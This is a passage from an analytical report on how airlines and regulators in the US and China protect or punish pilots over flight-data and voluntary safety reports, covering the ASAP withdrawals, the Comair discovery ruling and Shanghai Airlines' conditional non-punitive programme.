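Part 193 restricts the FAA and any agency that receives the data from it, but not the courts. An injured passenger can ask a court to order the airline itself to produce the data. AVweb wrote that a plaintiff hurt in a hard landing would love to prove that the airline already had data showing many earlier hard landings.

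*Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs Among Small-Scale Operators* (Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2012), a study for the FAA, cites two federal district court decisions from the 1990s on safety data that airlines had collected voluntarily. Both courts refused to recognise a privilege for self-critical evaluation, but one recognised a new, qualified privilege and did not make the airline hand over its data.

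### What stops an airline from disciplining its pilots

Section 13.401 binds only the FAA, so federal law does not forbid US airlines to discipline pilots over flight data, although popular accounts sometimes say it does. In its 2000 draft, the agency wrote that pilots' fears of punishment by airline management were outside its purview, and suggested that unions and airlines might settle the matter. Lowe and colleagues also state explicitly that the regulation does not address discipline within an airline. Pilots without a union depend on company policy, which management may be able to change.

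The two protections are easy to confuse because they can appear in the same document. In its guidance, the FAA asks airlines to attach any agreement with the pilots' union to the plan they submit for approval. An airline that broke the agreement might therefore also violate its approved plan, which could give the FAA grounds to withdraw approval. Withdrawal would hurt the pilots, who would lose their protection from the FAA because of their employer's breach.

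Unions and airlines negotiate these agreements one by one. The *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), sets out the terms pilots want. It is a model rather than a particular US airline's contract.

Under the template, the gatekeeper is a pilots' representative and cannot be someone who supervises pilots for management. Before the monitoring group can learn who flew the steep approach, every member must agree that it needs to know, so the pilots' representatives in the group have a veto. If all agree, the gatekeeper identifies the crew, notifies them and tells them that they may bring a union representative to any interview.

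Short of that, the representative can ask the crew what happened and report back without naming them. The airline may not punish crew members who decline to answer. If the crew should have reported the event and did not, the representative can ask them to file a late report, which the airline must treat as on time. Such a clause would have given the Manchester crew a way to report their hard landing after engineers found the crack.

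The group can also ask a pilot to take extra training. The training must stay confidential and must not be a test or a form of discipline. These terms address ALPA's concern that an airline can use unusual training requirements to retaliate quietly against a pilot.

The airline may record that it held an interview or gave training, but not the pilot's name, and it must put nothing in the pilot's personnel file. It must delete identifiable data once the legal minimum period ends, or after an agreed period if the law sets none. The two sides have to define "identifiable", because a date, a route and an aircraft type may together identify a crew. Because so much is deleted, the airline may not notice when the same pilot makes the same mistake a year later.

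Either side can revoke the agreement after proven non-compliance, misuse of data or a breach of confidentiality, and the people responsible must be held accountable. Revocation punishes an airline that values its programme, but the template has no clause covering data the airline already holds when the agreement ends. The FAA's rule gives pilots more protection on this point because it continues to cover earlier data after a withdrawal.

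The template also does not specify what an airline may do once the group has unanimously identified a crew. It describes the programme as a safety tool, not a disciplinary one, but it neither lists the acts for which a crew would lose protection nor expressly bars disciplining an identified crew. A real agreement would need to settle this, because a crew that had flown recklessly is the most likely to be identified.

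Such details were central to the PAL Airlines negotiations in Canada. Management rejected the union's detailed proposal and offered wording that, by ALPA's account, promised little more than a nonpunitive programme. ALPA replied that pilots needed many other protections, including pilot volunteers to act as intermediaries between managers and crews.

An addendum from IFALPA (2025) leaves these terms unchanged and covers only self-assessment systems, software that lets pilots review data from their own flights. Airlines may never use these systems for discipline, partly because nobody routinely validates the data. A flight appears only if all its pilots consent, and pilots can opt out without penalty. The airline may not use the system to identify or contact anyone, and the software may not compare a pilot with the fleet average.

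The ban on comparisons reflects a worry that pilots will fly to improve their scores. They may do so even if hard landings carry no penalty. IFALPA's *Pilot Self-Assessment Systems* warns that a pilot who tries for smoother touchdowns may learn to land too far down the runway.

### How many airlines joined, and why

Nine US carriers had flight data programmes when the FAA published its draft in July 2000, and 12 had them by October 2001, nearly all of them major airlines. The agency expected the whole industry to follow within twenty years. An undated FAA table, probably from the following decade, lists programmes at 33 of 94 large-airline certificate holders, or 35%. The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a Federal Register notice from January, reports 57 carriers with existing programmes and 12 with new ones. The programmes are still voluntary. The notice does not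 give the number of carriers that could have joined, so its figures do not show what share of the industry takes part.

The data cover more flying than the number of participating carriers suggests, because big airlines joined first. According to AeroSafety World (2009), the airlines in an FAA scheme that pools flight data and voluntary reports accounted for about 75% of all US flights in 2008. Lowe and colleagues write, citing a 2010 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, that airlines with approved programmes operated most scheduled airline flights, but only 17% of smaller carriers had an approved programme.

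Growth after 2001 is consistent with protection having encouraged airlines to join, but they had other reasons too. The FAA's trial documented savings on fuel, engines, brakes and insurance. AVweb reported that at least four US airlines had programmes before the FAA published its draft, though they already had the agency's informal promise. The rule protects small and large carriers equally, so it cannot explain why so few small ones joined. The GAO found that fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment had deterred carriers, especially smaller ones, from voluntary safety programmes. It also found that the FAA did not know why particular carriers stayed out.

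Formal protections may not be enough to reassure pilots. Lowe and colleagues surveyed 83 of about 180 pilots in a government flying unit that had run a programme since 2006. They described the unit's protections against discipline as "extremely strong", yet 46% of the pilots worried that it would use the data for discipline. Many of the same pilots were among the 45% who worried about enforcement action, which section 13.401 rules out in nearly all cases. The survey covers one unusual employer, and its anonymous online form could not prevent repeat responses.

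### What happened to the exceedances

Pilots at Alaska Airlines responded quickly when the airline published flight data without naming anyone, according to an anonymous senior captain there. After a 2002 FAA directive on Boeing 737s, the airline told its pilots not to raise the spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and slow the aircraft, above 270 knots. The following month it published data showing 45 breaches, most lasting only seconds. The month after that, there was one breach. The captain spoke to Dominic Gates for *Pilots*, a Seattle Times article about Alaska's sister carrier Horizon Air, whose pilots' union was accusing managers of misusing flight data.

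If the captain remembered the numbers correctly, the fall is too large to dismiss easily as chance. But the rule was new, and some pilots may have broken it out of ignorance or habit. It was also easy to follow, since pilots only had to slow down before raising the spoilers. A fatigued crew that misjudges a descent may need more than a reminder. The case also doesn't show that protection caused the improvement, because pilots who expected a fine for the next breach might have stopped just as quickly.

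Lowe and colleagues had better data on a similar question. They tracked two kinds of exceedance, steep descents and speeding below 10,000 feet, over 5,194 Learjet flights between July 2006 and November 2010. They tested whether the rates fell after the unit sent its pilots quarterly reports about these exceedances. The reports explained the risk and how to avoid it, and did not name anyone. The rate of steep descents fell by a statistically significant amount after 5 of 11 reports, and the rate of speeding did so after 2 of 9. Neither rate rose significantly after any report.

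The analysis allowed for the general downward trend, so it is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. But the reports highlighted rates that had recently gone up, and an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a better one anyway. The researchers also worked for the FAA, which promotes these programmes.

Both cases show that an airline can sometimes correct its pilots without knowing who they are. Neither airline tried punishment, so we can't tell from these cases what effect it would have had. Shanghai Airlines offers a better test because it kept measuring the same exceedances while it changed how it punished pilots for them.

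## When US pilots and airlines stopped trusting the promise

Besides flight data, US airlines collect voluntary reports of errors and hazards from pilots, mechanics and other staff through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Between 2006 and 2010, five employee groups at four airlines stopped taking part, most of them because they thought reporting could get them punished.

### How a review committee handles a report

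The airline, the union and the FAA sign an agreement, and each appoints a member to an event review committee. Suppose a captain reports that she descended below her assigned altitude while distracted by a checklist. The committee decides whether to accept her report, may interview her, and chooses a remedy such as training or counselling. It decides by consensus, which the FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), defines as a decision every member can accept, even if some would have preferred another. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

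If the committee accepts the report and the captain completes the remedy, the FAA takes no action against her. The airline may not use her report to discipline her, and should keep the remedy out of her training record and personnel file. Unlike section 13.401, ASAP therefore binds the airline as well as the FAA.

The committee must exclude reports of reckless conduct, knowing violations (except some made in an emergency) and events outside the employee's job. It must also exclude reports involving what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may exclude a repeat of an error it has already dealt with. The FAA and the airline may use everything in a Big Five report against the employee. They may not use the text of other excluded reports, but the FAA's committee member passes the date, flight number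 and apparent violation to the agency, which can open its own investigation.

Admitting a deliberate shortcut is therefore risky. If a mechanic knowingly skipped a required step to save time, as the phlebotomist did with her labels, the committee would have to exclude the report, and the FAA could investigate. Marx's figures suggest that such shortcuts contribute to many maintenance mishaps, so this exclusion may discourage some of the most useful reports.

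The FAA's earlier guidance, *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2002), was stricter on most terms. Employees typically had 24 hours to report an event, unless nobody else knew about it. Committees can now accept late reports if that would serve safety. When the FAA had enough independent evidence of a violation, it closed an accepted report with a warning notice or a letter of correction, a practice it ended in October 2015. Since 2018, the law has required committees to presume that a report qualifies.

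The 2002 guidance also made programmes expire unless the parties renewed them every two years. Programmes now continue by default, with a review every two years, but any party can still withdraw at any time for any reason.

### Why the pilots left

American Airlines started the first ASAP in 1994. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators had nearly 170 programmes between them, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), but pilots at four airlines had stopped reporting through theirs during the previous two years. Mechanics at one of those airlines did the same in 2010.

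| Staff | Stopped | Returned | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta pilots | December 2006 | January 2009 | Interviews and flying tests after a report |
| American pilots | October 2008 | March 2009 | Discipline for inadvertent errors |
| Comair pilots | October 2008 | Agreed to return, date unclear | Treatment of pilots who reported |
| US Airways pilots | December 2008 | March 2009 | Possible discipline when someone else also reported the event |
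| Comair mechanics | August 2010 | No reported return | Punishment of mechanics who reported |

At Delta, the dispute was partly about whether extra checks count as punishment. According to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, union representatives objected to Delta giving check rides, which test flying skill in a simulator, to pilots who had reported errors. Delta managers told the auditors that the union wanted a "hands-off" policy and considered even interviews inappropriate. But without an interview, a committee may not find out why an error happened.

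American's pilot union, the Allied Pilots Association, accused the airline of disciplining captains for inadvertent lapses, according to NBC DFW. A company spokesman replied that American had wanted to keep the existing terms but the union had refused to extend them. The auditors found that the two sides could not agree on when American could discipline a pilot over a reported event if it also had evidence from another source.

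According to a newspaper report copied on the Jetcareers pilots' forum, *Much-lauded American Airlines safety program likely ends next month*, American offered to give up discipline for lapses that did not involve reckless behaviour. The terms were close to a just culture, but a union official, Kevin Cornwell, said the pilots would not accept "any process that labels our pilots as reckless". Such an offer does little to reassure pilots who do not trust whoever decides what counts as reckless, which is Dekker's point about who draws the line.

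The union at US Airways worried that the airline would start disciplining pilots over what was in their ASAP reports. Its spokesman, James Ray, told the travel blogger Cranky Flier that this had never happened, but "it would just be a matter of time" (*US Airways Pilots End ASAP Participation*, 2008). He gave the example of a pilot who hits a baggage cart with a wingtip and reports it. If a baggage handler then reports that the pilot was taxiing recklessly fast, the airline could use the handler's report against the pilot.

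Leaving the programme would not help that pilot. As the blogger pointed out, the handler would still report the collision, and the airline could still act on it. All the other pilots would lose protection for errors that nobody else saw. Ray gave a better explanation, that pulling out "might create some leverage" over the company. The airline valued the reports, and the pilots could withhold them until it put stronger protection in writing.

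Contract bargaining also played a part at American, where the programme ended during negotiations. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) warned both sides against making safety "a bargaining chip". The programme had to be renewed every two years, which gave them a regular opportunity to do so. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought that without the renewal requirement the problems "probably would not have come up". Rory Kay, ALPA's safety chairman, wanted to keep some form of renewal because the people involved change, and new people have to build trust again.

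These lapses are weak evidence that punishment stops people from reporting. The unions at Delta and American complained about things they said had happened to pilots, but the US Airways union conceded that no pilot had yet been punished. The decisions to leave were also collective, so they don't show how many individual pilots would have stopped reporting on their own.

### The case against immunity

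Airlines had some reason to resist the unions' demands. If a report protected a pilot even when the airline had independent evidence, a reckless pilot could escape discipline by filing one quickly.

A death in El Paso, Texas, had already raised this worry. On 16 January 2006, a contract mechanic was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran up the engine. Within a day the pilots asked for protection under ASAP, and the committee accepted their report. The FAA's member on the committee had once flown for the same airline. Another FAA inspector complained that the pilots had been reckless, but accident investigators listed the airline's poor training of contract mechanics among the contributing factors. The pilots received warning letters, and the FAA's own investigation recommended fining the airline $55,000.

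The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, because officials investigate them anyway. The FAA refused, arguing that pilots might be more candid in a report written within a day than in a later interview with investigators. The 2020 guidance still does not list accidents as grounds for exclusion.

### A court orders Comair to hand over its reports

Pilots and airlines also worried about lawsuits. On 27 August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. People suing Comair asked for its ASAP reports. They accused the airline of failing to address "serious safety problems", according to the trade publication AIN (2008). A magistrate judge ordered Comair to produce the reports in January 2008, and District Judge Karl Forester upheld the order the following month.

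Forester reasoned that Congress had protected the reports from freedom of information requests but not from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that Part 193, the FAA's confidentiality regulation, expressly allows disclosure when a court orders it. Forester also expected that a court order would keep the reports out of the press.

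ALPA's president, Prater, said the ruling could destroy the programme nationwide (Claims Journal, 2008). Southwest Airlines supported its rival Comair in a brief to the court. Forester was unmoved, writing that Comair's argument "brings to mind cymbals banging together very loudly". Forester said Congress or the FAA should change the rules if the reports were supposed to be off limits in lawsuits.

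The ruling does not seem to have caused the lapses. Delta's pilots had left more than a year before it, and the disputes at American and US Airways were about discipline by the airline. Comair's pilots left eight months after the ruling, but the auditors attributed that to a disagreement over how the airline treated pilots who reported.

The ruling did not destroy ASAP either. Pilots at the three biggest airlines came back without any new protection from the courts. According to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011), 62 of 94 US carriers had a programme in January 2011. Pilots may have written more guarded reports after the ruling, which a count of programmes would not measure.

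AeroSafety World cites an estimate, by the Flight Safety Foundation and others, that about 98% of the information from voluntary disclosure would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. It does not explain the basis for this figure. The Comair ruling was also a milder threat than the one in the estimate, because the plaintiffs were suing the airline over a crash, not prosecuting pilots for what they had reported.

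### The pilots return and the mechanics leave

Delta and its pilots agreed to restart their programme on 28 January 2009, after the FAA urged them to. They based the new version on the programme at Northwest, which had merged with Delta the previous October. US Airways announced its agreement on 23 March, and American followed on 27 March. According to FlightGlobal, American's union told its members that the new terms protected pilots adequately, but the union's announcement did not describe the terms. BizJournals' *Comair Reinstates Safety Program*, an undated notice, records that Comair's pilots also agreed to return.

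The unions do not appear to have won their main demand in the FAA's standard terms. Under the 2020 guidance, an airline may still discipline an employee using evidence it obtained independently of the employee's report, and the FAA does not accept agreements that depart from the guidance. If a committee accepted a report from the pilot who hit the baggage cart, the FAA would take no action, but the airline could still discipline the pilot based on what the baggage handler said.

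The mechanics' union at Comair, which represented 530 mechanics and related employees, withdrew from the FAA safety programme in August 2010, two years after joining. The union accused Comair and the FAA of punishing members who had reported errors, and of excluding the union from decisions they were all supposed to make together. "They'll find the mechanic made an error and then just write the guy up," a union spokesman said in AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program*. Comair denied the charges and said it supported the programme. The union said similar programmes worked well at more than 35 other carriers, which suggests it objected to how Comair and local FAA staff ran this one.

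### How many reports the airlines lost

No public figures show how many reports any of these airlines received before, during or after its lapse. The airlines stored the reports on their own computers, and strict confidentiality rules kept even the Transportation Department's auditors from seeing them. The FAA now keeps aggregate figures on an internal site and protects them from public release.

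The auditors mention one unnamed carrier that received 310 reports in a single quarter. At that rate, an airline would lose about 2,500 reports in a two-year lapse. The loss of information might be smaller, because pilots could still report to NASA. American also said it would set up a confidential hotline.

NASA's database is public, but NASA removes the names of the airlines. This confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also makes it hard to measure how much less they report when they lose trust. Researchers cannot use the database to find out whether American's pilots sent NASA more reports after October 2008, and an airline could not rely on it to learn what was going wrong in its own operations.

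### Horizon Air's monitoring team resigns

The dispute at Horizon Air, Alaska Airlines' sister carrier, was over flight data, which pilots cannot withhold. In July 2019 the pilots' union wrote to the parent company's board, alleging that managers had "maliciously and improperly" used protected flight data against the pilots involved in a "safety-critical event" the previous summer. The union did not describe the event. It said the whole monitoring team, including the company's own representatives, had resigned over this misuse. It also accused John Hornibrook, the head of flight operations, of overriding the gatekeepers' decisions, and said managers had identified crews when describing incidents in training classes.

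Bobbie Egan, a company spokeswoman, denied this. She told Gates that the company had not known who the crew in the 2018 event were, and that it had never punished a pilot over an event found through flight data and never would. If the company's representatives did resign, that would support the union's case, since they had less reason than union members to take the union's side. But the union's letter is the only source for the resignations, and Egan does not address them in her quoted replies.

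In an email on 27 November 2019, Hornibrook, Horizon Air's flight operations chief, listed incidents from the previous two days. Two aircraft had exceeded speed limits, two crews had set off the control-column vibration that warns of an approaching stall, and another flight had taken off with an error of 9,000 pounds in its recorded weight. "If we sit back and do nothing, we will have an accident," he wrote. The Seattle Times obtained the email for an article republished as AviationPros' *Flight Operations Chief at Horizon Air Raises Alarm Over Pilots' Safety Culture* (2019). Hornibrook blamed most of the mistakes on crews not following procedure, and told managers and senior pilots to "hold the pilots accountable".

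A Horizon pilot called the memo "incredibly melodramatic". The pilot said the company now penalised anyone who exceeded its own speed limits, which it had set 10 knots below the official ones, even though a gust could push an aircraft over them. An Alaska captain agreed that going slightly over the official limit for a few seconds was routine and usually harmless.

A monitoring team could help settle such an argument. It could check whether speeding had become more common over several months, since two bad days may be chance. It could also study the rest of the data and ask the crews whether gusts or inattention were the cause. Horizon had a programme by the end of 2019, either restarted or never stopped, and Egan said then that it followed FAA guidance. But if the union's account is right, the airline lost the people who did this work in 2018.

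Withdrawing from ASAP immediately cuts off a source of information. When the FAA asked airlines what made ASAP difficult to run, they most often said that employees feared reprisals or lacked trust. For flight data programmes, they most often cited the cost and work involved.

When a monitoring team resigns, the recorders keep running and software can still flag every fast descent. But the airline no longer has a gatekeeper whom pilots trust to ask the crew what happened. This loss is easier to overlook than a drop in voluntary reports because the airline still has as much flight data as before.

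## Shanghai Airlines: the same data before and after punishment was limited

In the early 2000s Shanghai Airlines had plenty of flight data, but its crews would not explain it. From 2005 the airline punished pilots less but kept recording their flights. Comparing the two periods could show whether pilots talk more when they have less fear of punishment, and whether they also fly worse.

In 1997 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) ordered airlines to fit quick access recorders to every aircraft that could take one. According to *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009), the main account of the Shanghai programme, the CAAC wanted data for investigating incidents. Until then, to get this data, airlines had to remove the crash recorder and leave it at a laboratory for days. Unlike US airlines, Chinese airlines had to record the data, but the CAAC largely let them decide what to do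 with it.

Many airlines used the data to fine or suspend pilots for exceeding set flight limits. Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain in China, said that pilots felt the "QAR police" (after the recorder's initials) were watching them, and that the pressure impaired their judgement.

### Silent crews and captains who kept the controls

Shanghai Airlines started its programme in 2000. When the software flagged a hard landing or an unstable approach, safety staff interviewed the crew. The crew's manager then called them in and punished them, and the airline sent all its pilots a notice naming the crew.

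Fan Hai-xiang, who directed the airline's flight training centre, told Rosenkrans that crews said as little as possible in these interviews, to keep themselves and their colleagues out of trouble. The information they did give was often two or three weeks old.

Managers also punished captains for their first officers' mistakes, so captains began to do more of the flying themselves. First officers therefore lost practice that they would need as captains. The exceedance count would not have reflected this loss, and may even have fallen, since an experienced captain probably lands better than a first officer.

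Fan gave no figures for how many landings captains took over. He also designed the programme that replaced this one, so he had a reason to stress the old one's faults. But his own office had taken part in the failure he described, and pilots with nothing to gain from an interview would probably say little.

### Four landings under the old and new rules

The CAAC started urging airlines to adopt non-punitive programmes in 2003. Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) reported that such programmes would also become an international standard for operators of some airliners on 1 January 2005. Fan presented his ideas at a 2004 seminar held by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. When the audience asked whether his system was punitive or non-punitive, he said it would be "less punitive".

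Senior managers agreed to protect pilots who had smaller exceedances but insisted on naming the crews involved in the worst ones. The airline tried the new rules in 2005 and fully adopted them in 2006, under the name "conditional nonpunitive FOQA". A crew got full protection for a minor or moderate exceedance only if they reported it within 48 hours, the recorded data confirmed their report, and they had not had a related exceedance in the previous 12 months.

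Rosenkrans reproduces the airline's chart, which shows how both sets of rules apply to landings of increasing force. A normal landing registers less than 1.1 g. The table applies to a crew that has had no related exceedance in the past year.

| Landing | Typical Chinese programme | Shanghai, if the crew reports in time | Shanghai, if the crew does not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 g (minor) | Counselling | No action beyond tracking trends | Loss of guaranteed protection |
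| 1.6 g (moderate) | Fine, suspension or naming, as the manager chooses | Counselling, without telling the manager who it was | Counselling, and the manager learns who it was |
| 1.8 g (severe) | Fine, suspension or naming, as the manager chooses | Discipline, but no names in any notice to pilots | Discipline, and a notice may name the crew |
| 2.0 g (severe hard landing) | Fine, suspension or naming, as the manager chooses | Suspension, retraining, naming and possibly a fine | The same |

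The article's text says that every severe exceedance leads to pilots being named, which is harsher than the chart. Suspension lasted 30 days, and the airline did not dismiss pilots over these events. The regulator, the CAAC, investigated landings above 2.0 g and any that caused damage, so it would have investigated a landing like the 2.66 g one at Manchester.

The new rules made the most difference for landings at 1.6 g, after which a crew that reported promptly would now have a private talk instead of facing a possible suspension. Reporting a 2.0 g landing gave the crew no benefit, even though the airline would especially want a candid explanation of a landing that hard.

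The rules also took power away from middle managers, some of whom objected. After the first notice without names, the manager of two Boeing 737 fleets asked Fan who had made the mistake. He said he would do nothing in his own fleet if the crew belonged to another. Fan told him only that the aircraft was a 737, and asked him to solve the problem in his fleet instead of looking for a person. Only an independent quality supervisor could disclose a crew's identity.

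Pilots' representatives helped choose which measurements the airline recorded and what counted as an exceedance. They also persuaded the airline not to name crews for one type of exceedance. Fan said pilots accepted punishment for big mistakes but resented it for small ones. This may be why they tolerated a scheme that IFALPA's template would not allow.

### More reports, but of what?

Crews filed 4 reports in 2004, the last year of the old programme. They filed 262 in 2005, counting from February, then 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. The 1,518 reports from 2005 to 2007 led to 77 notices to pilots, and the airline disclosed crews' names nine times. Fan said the rate of exceedances did not rise, and that captains again felt comfortable letting first officers fly.

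Rosenkrans does not report how many flights the airline made each year. A growing airline would receive more reports, but growth cannot explain a jump from 4 to 262 in a year.

Leniency is one explanation for the jump. Another is that the airline had made it risky not to report. Suppose a captain feels a firm touchdown and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it reached 1.6 g. Reporting it brought no benefit under the old rules, but now a few minutes of writing removes the risk that the captain's manager will learn who was flying. It makes sense to report every such landing, even though four out of five will turn out to have been below 1.6 g.

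The reports fit this pattern. Most were about hard landings, long landings or other events that crews only suspected had happened, often because they had misunderstood what counted as an exceedance. The article calls them "required" reports, so they were not purely voluntary.

According to the airline's breakdown, hard landings made up 29% of the reports, steep banks 25%, fast descents 24%, long landings 13% and flap speeds 1%. The recorder measured all of these, so 92% of the reports were about things the airline could have found in its data. The remaining 8%, about 120 reports over three years, included suggestions from crews and may have described hazards that no sensor captures.

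The other reports could still be useful, because a crew writing within two days can explain a landing they would barely remember three weeks later. But they are not good evidence that pilots became willing to admit errors nobody would otherwise have discovered. The airline could punish pilots for failing to report an event only if the recorder showed it, and the recorder would not show that a pilot had misheard a controller and corrected the mistake before the aircraft moved off course.

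Shanghai Airlines introduced leniency and the penalty for not reporting at the same time, so the effect of each cannot be determined from its figures. The airline could have tested them separately by giving one fleet leniency with no reporting condition and another fleet the full scheme. If reports had risen equally in both fleets, the penalty would have added little.

### Did pilots fly worse when they had less to fear?

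The exceedance rate is the better evidence on deterrence because it comes from the recorders. According to Fan, the rate did not rise after the airline stopped fining pilots for moderate exceedances. It should have risen if the fear of a fine had been keeping landings soft.

If Fan is right, first officers were also flying more by then. They are less experienced, so their landings should have pushed the rate up, and a flat rate would mean that something else had improved. Pilots also could not easily game the measure by floating down the runway, because the airline monitored long landings too.

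However, the airline published no exceedance rates, only Fan's remark about them. It had adjusted its limits during the old programme and may have done so again. It also kept its harshest penalties for the hardest landings. At most, the case suggests that an airline can stop punishing small exceedances without losing much deterrence, as long as pilots know it will still punish large ones.

The Shanghai Airlines data had no comparison group. Every Chinese airline sent monthly trend data, without names, to the CAAC's regional offices, and in 2009 a CAAC official, Fang Jun, said that some airlines still used their data mainly to punish pilots. The regulator could have compared exceedances at those airlines with those at Shanghai Airlines. Rosenkrans mentions no such comparison, though the CAAC was already promoting Shanghai's programme as a benchmark.

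### The regulator's case for discipline

Twelve years later the CAAC was putting much more weight on discipline. *Strengthen Behavior and Discipline Construction of Aviation Safety Staff* (2021), which the CAAC presented to an ICAO regional safety meeting, describes discipline standards that it issued for flight crews in 2018 and extended to all safety staff in January 2020. One regional office was testing a list of types of misconduct and a system for scoring pilots' conduct in flight, in training and in daily life. The CAAC named "No-punishment" as one of six typical problems to correct, along with "No-compliance" and "No-accountability". It described the result as a "positive and just safety culture", so regulators can use the language of just culture for quite different policies.

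As evidence, the CAAC cited a drop in events caused by human factors in the northeast, where it had finished scoring pilots, mechanics, controllers, dispatchers and security staff by the end of 2020. These events fell month by month from September and reached zero in December. The total for the last quarter was 59% lower than in the previous quarter and 55% lower than a year earlier. The CAAC also cited Chinese airlines' record of more than ten years without a fatal accident.

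The CAAC put the rate of major accidents over the decade to 2010 at 0.097 per million flight hours. At that rate, airlines would have had between eight and nine major accidents in the 89.43 million hours they had flown since the last fatal accident. They had none, and luck is a poor explanation for that ten-year record. But the record began in 2010 and the discipline standards for crews date from 2018, so most of the safe decade came before the policy that the paper credits.

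The northeastern figures have the right timing but are harder to interpret. The previous quarter included the summer, which the CAAC described as a higher-risk season, so some of the 59% fall may be seasonal. A comparison with the same quarter of 2019 avoids that problem but is affected by the pandemic. The paper doesn't give the number of flights, so readers cannot tell how much of the 55% fall came from less flying.

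Even with the same number of flights, fewer recorded events may mean safer work or less reporting. Suppose staff make 100 errors in a quarter and report 80 of them. A year later, they report 36, a fall of 55%. They might be making 45 errors and still reporting 80% of them, or still making 100 and reporting only 36%.

Scoring gives staff a reason to be careful and a reason to keep quiet, so it could reduce the number of known events by improving safety or by encouraging concealment. The paper does not explain how the region learned of its events. If events recorded by devices fell as much as events reported by people, it would be reasonable to believe that safety had improved. If only the reported events fell, concealment would be more likely. The CAAC did not publish separate figures for recorded and reported events.

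### An appeal for reports

The safe decade ended on 21 March 2022, when a China Eastern airliner crashed in Guangxi and killed 132 people. In May a Tibet Airlines jet caught fire after its pilots abandoned a take-off at Chongqing, and dozens of people suffered minor injuries.

On 19 May the CAAC appealed to frontline staff to report hazards. It wanted information from the workers and junior managers who are usually first to notice weaknesses, according to Reuters' *China seeks "whistleblowers" to plug aviation safety loopholes* (2022). Thomas's *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches* (2022) reports that the CAAC said staff should be "willing and dare" to speak up, and promised rewards and confidentiality.

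The CAAC presumably told people to dare to report because it thought some of them were afraid to. But the appeal does not prove that the discipline campaign had silenced anyone, or that unreported hazards caused either accident. The CAAC kept its discipline standards when it made the appeal, so it seems to have wanted both strict discipline and candid reports.

Xiamen Airlines pays bonuses for reports, lets staff file them by phone and removes names before experts study them. According to the airline's account in *Enhancing Safety Reporting Efficiency* (2025), published by the airlines' trade association, IATA, staff filed 21,365 voluntary reports in 2024 and participation rose by 30% in a year. Bonuses could encourage trivial reports, just as Shanghai Airlines' penalty for not reporting encouraged reports of events that had not happened. But Xiamen also says the reports led to 7,879 corrective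 actions, which implies that many of them contained useful information.

### China's current rules on punitive use

In 2003 the CAAC only encouraged airlines to run non-punitive flight data programmes that protect the data and their sources. China's operating rules for large airlines, *大型飞机公共航空运输承运人运行合格审定规则* (2024), issued by the Ministry of Transport that April, now require such programmes. The rules let airlines use data from quick access recorders to investigate accidents and incidents. They also list other permitted uses, subject to ICAO's standards on protecting safety data. These include the airline's monitoring programme, maintenance, and lawsuits unrelated to an event under investigation, but not disciplining pilots.

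The word "non-punitive" is open to interpretation. An annex of definitions, *定义*, describes a flight data programme as a tool for finding hazards, following trends and improving training, but does not specify what counts as punishment. An airline that suspends a pilot for a 2.0 g landing might argue, as Fan did, that its programme is still a conditional form of just culture.

The restriction also falls mainly on airlines. The same article requires them to regularly send the regulator statistics and trends, and it allows the regulator to inspect raw recorder data whenever it thinks this necessary. The article does not limit what the regulator may then do to a pilot. In the United States, by contrast, Section 13.401 restricts only the regulator.

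The CAAC also has access to far more data than it did in 2009, when its headquarters did not collect airlines' aggregate data. In *促进大数据分析在中小机场运行风险识别及共享* (2022), a paper for that year's ICAO assembly, China reported that it now gathers and analyses flight data from the whole airline fleet. It had used the data to find risky approaches and departures at small and medium-sized airports and warn crews about them, a form of learning that no single airline could manage alone.

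In *Classification and management method of errors and violations*, the Chinese researchers Wang, Wei and Zou (2024) complain that the industry concentrates on assigning responsibility after an event. They propose using flight data to score each pilot continuously for errors, which call for training, and for violations, which call for work on attitude and discipline. To separate the two, they asked 76 pilots to imagine that a colleague had repeatedly set off the same alert, and to rate the cause from 1 (entirely a lack of skill) to 5 (entirely bad habits or attitude). They divided each alert's average rating by 5 and classed the alert as a violation if the result was 0.5 or more.

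Hard landings scored 0.38 and so count as errors, which suggests that the pilots who took part would not have fined colleagues for them. But the cut-off is biased towards blame. A rating of 3 meant that the pilot could not tell, yet if everyone had chosen it, the alert would have scored 0.6 and counted as a violation. Flying too fast at low altitude scored 0.57, an average rating of 2.85, so the method would count it as a violation even though the pilots leaned slightly towards attributing it to a lack of skill.

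## Europe and Canada: a duty to report, protection for reporters, and the courts

In 2000 an interviewer on national television asked the head of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association why Denmark recorded far fewer incidents than Sweden, which had about as much civilian traffic. The association's head replied that controllers were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together. The authorities had prosecuted controllers over such cases, and the press was covering safety lapses aggressively.

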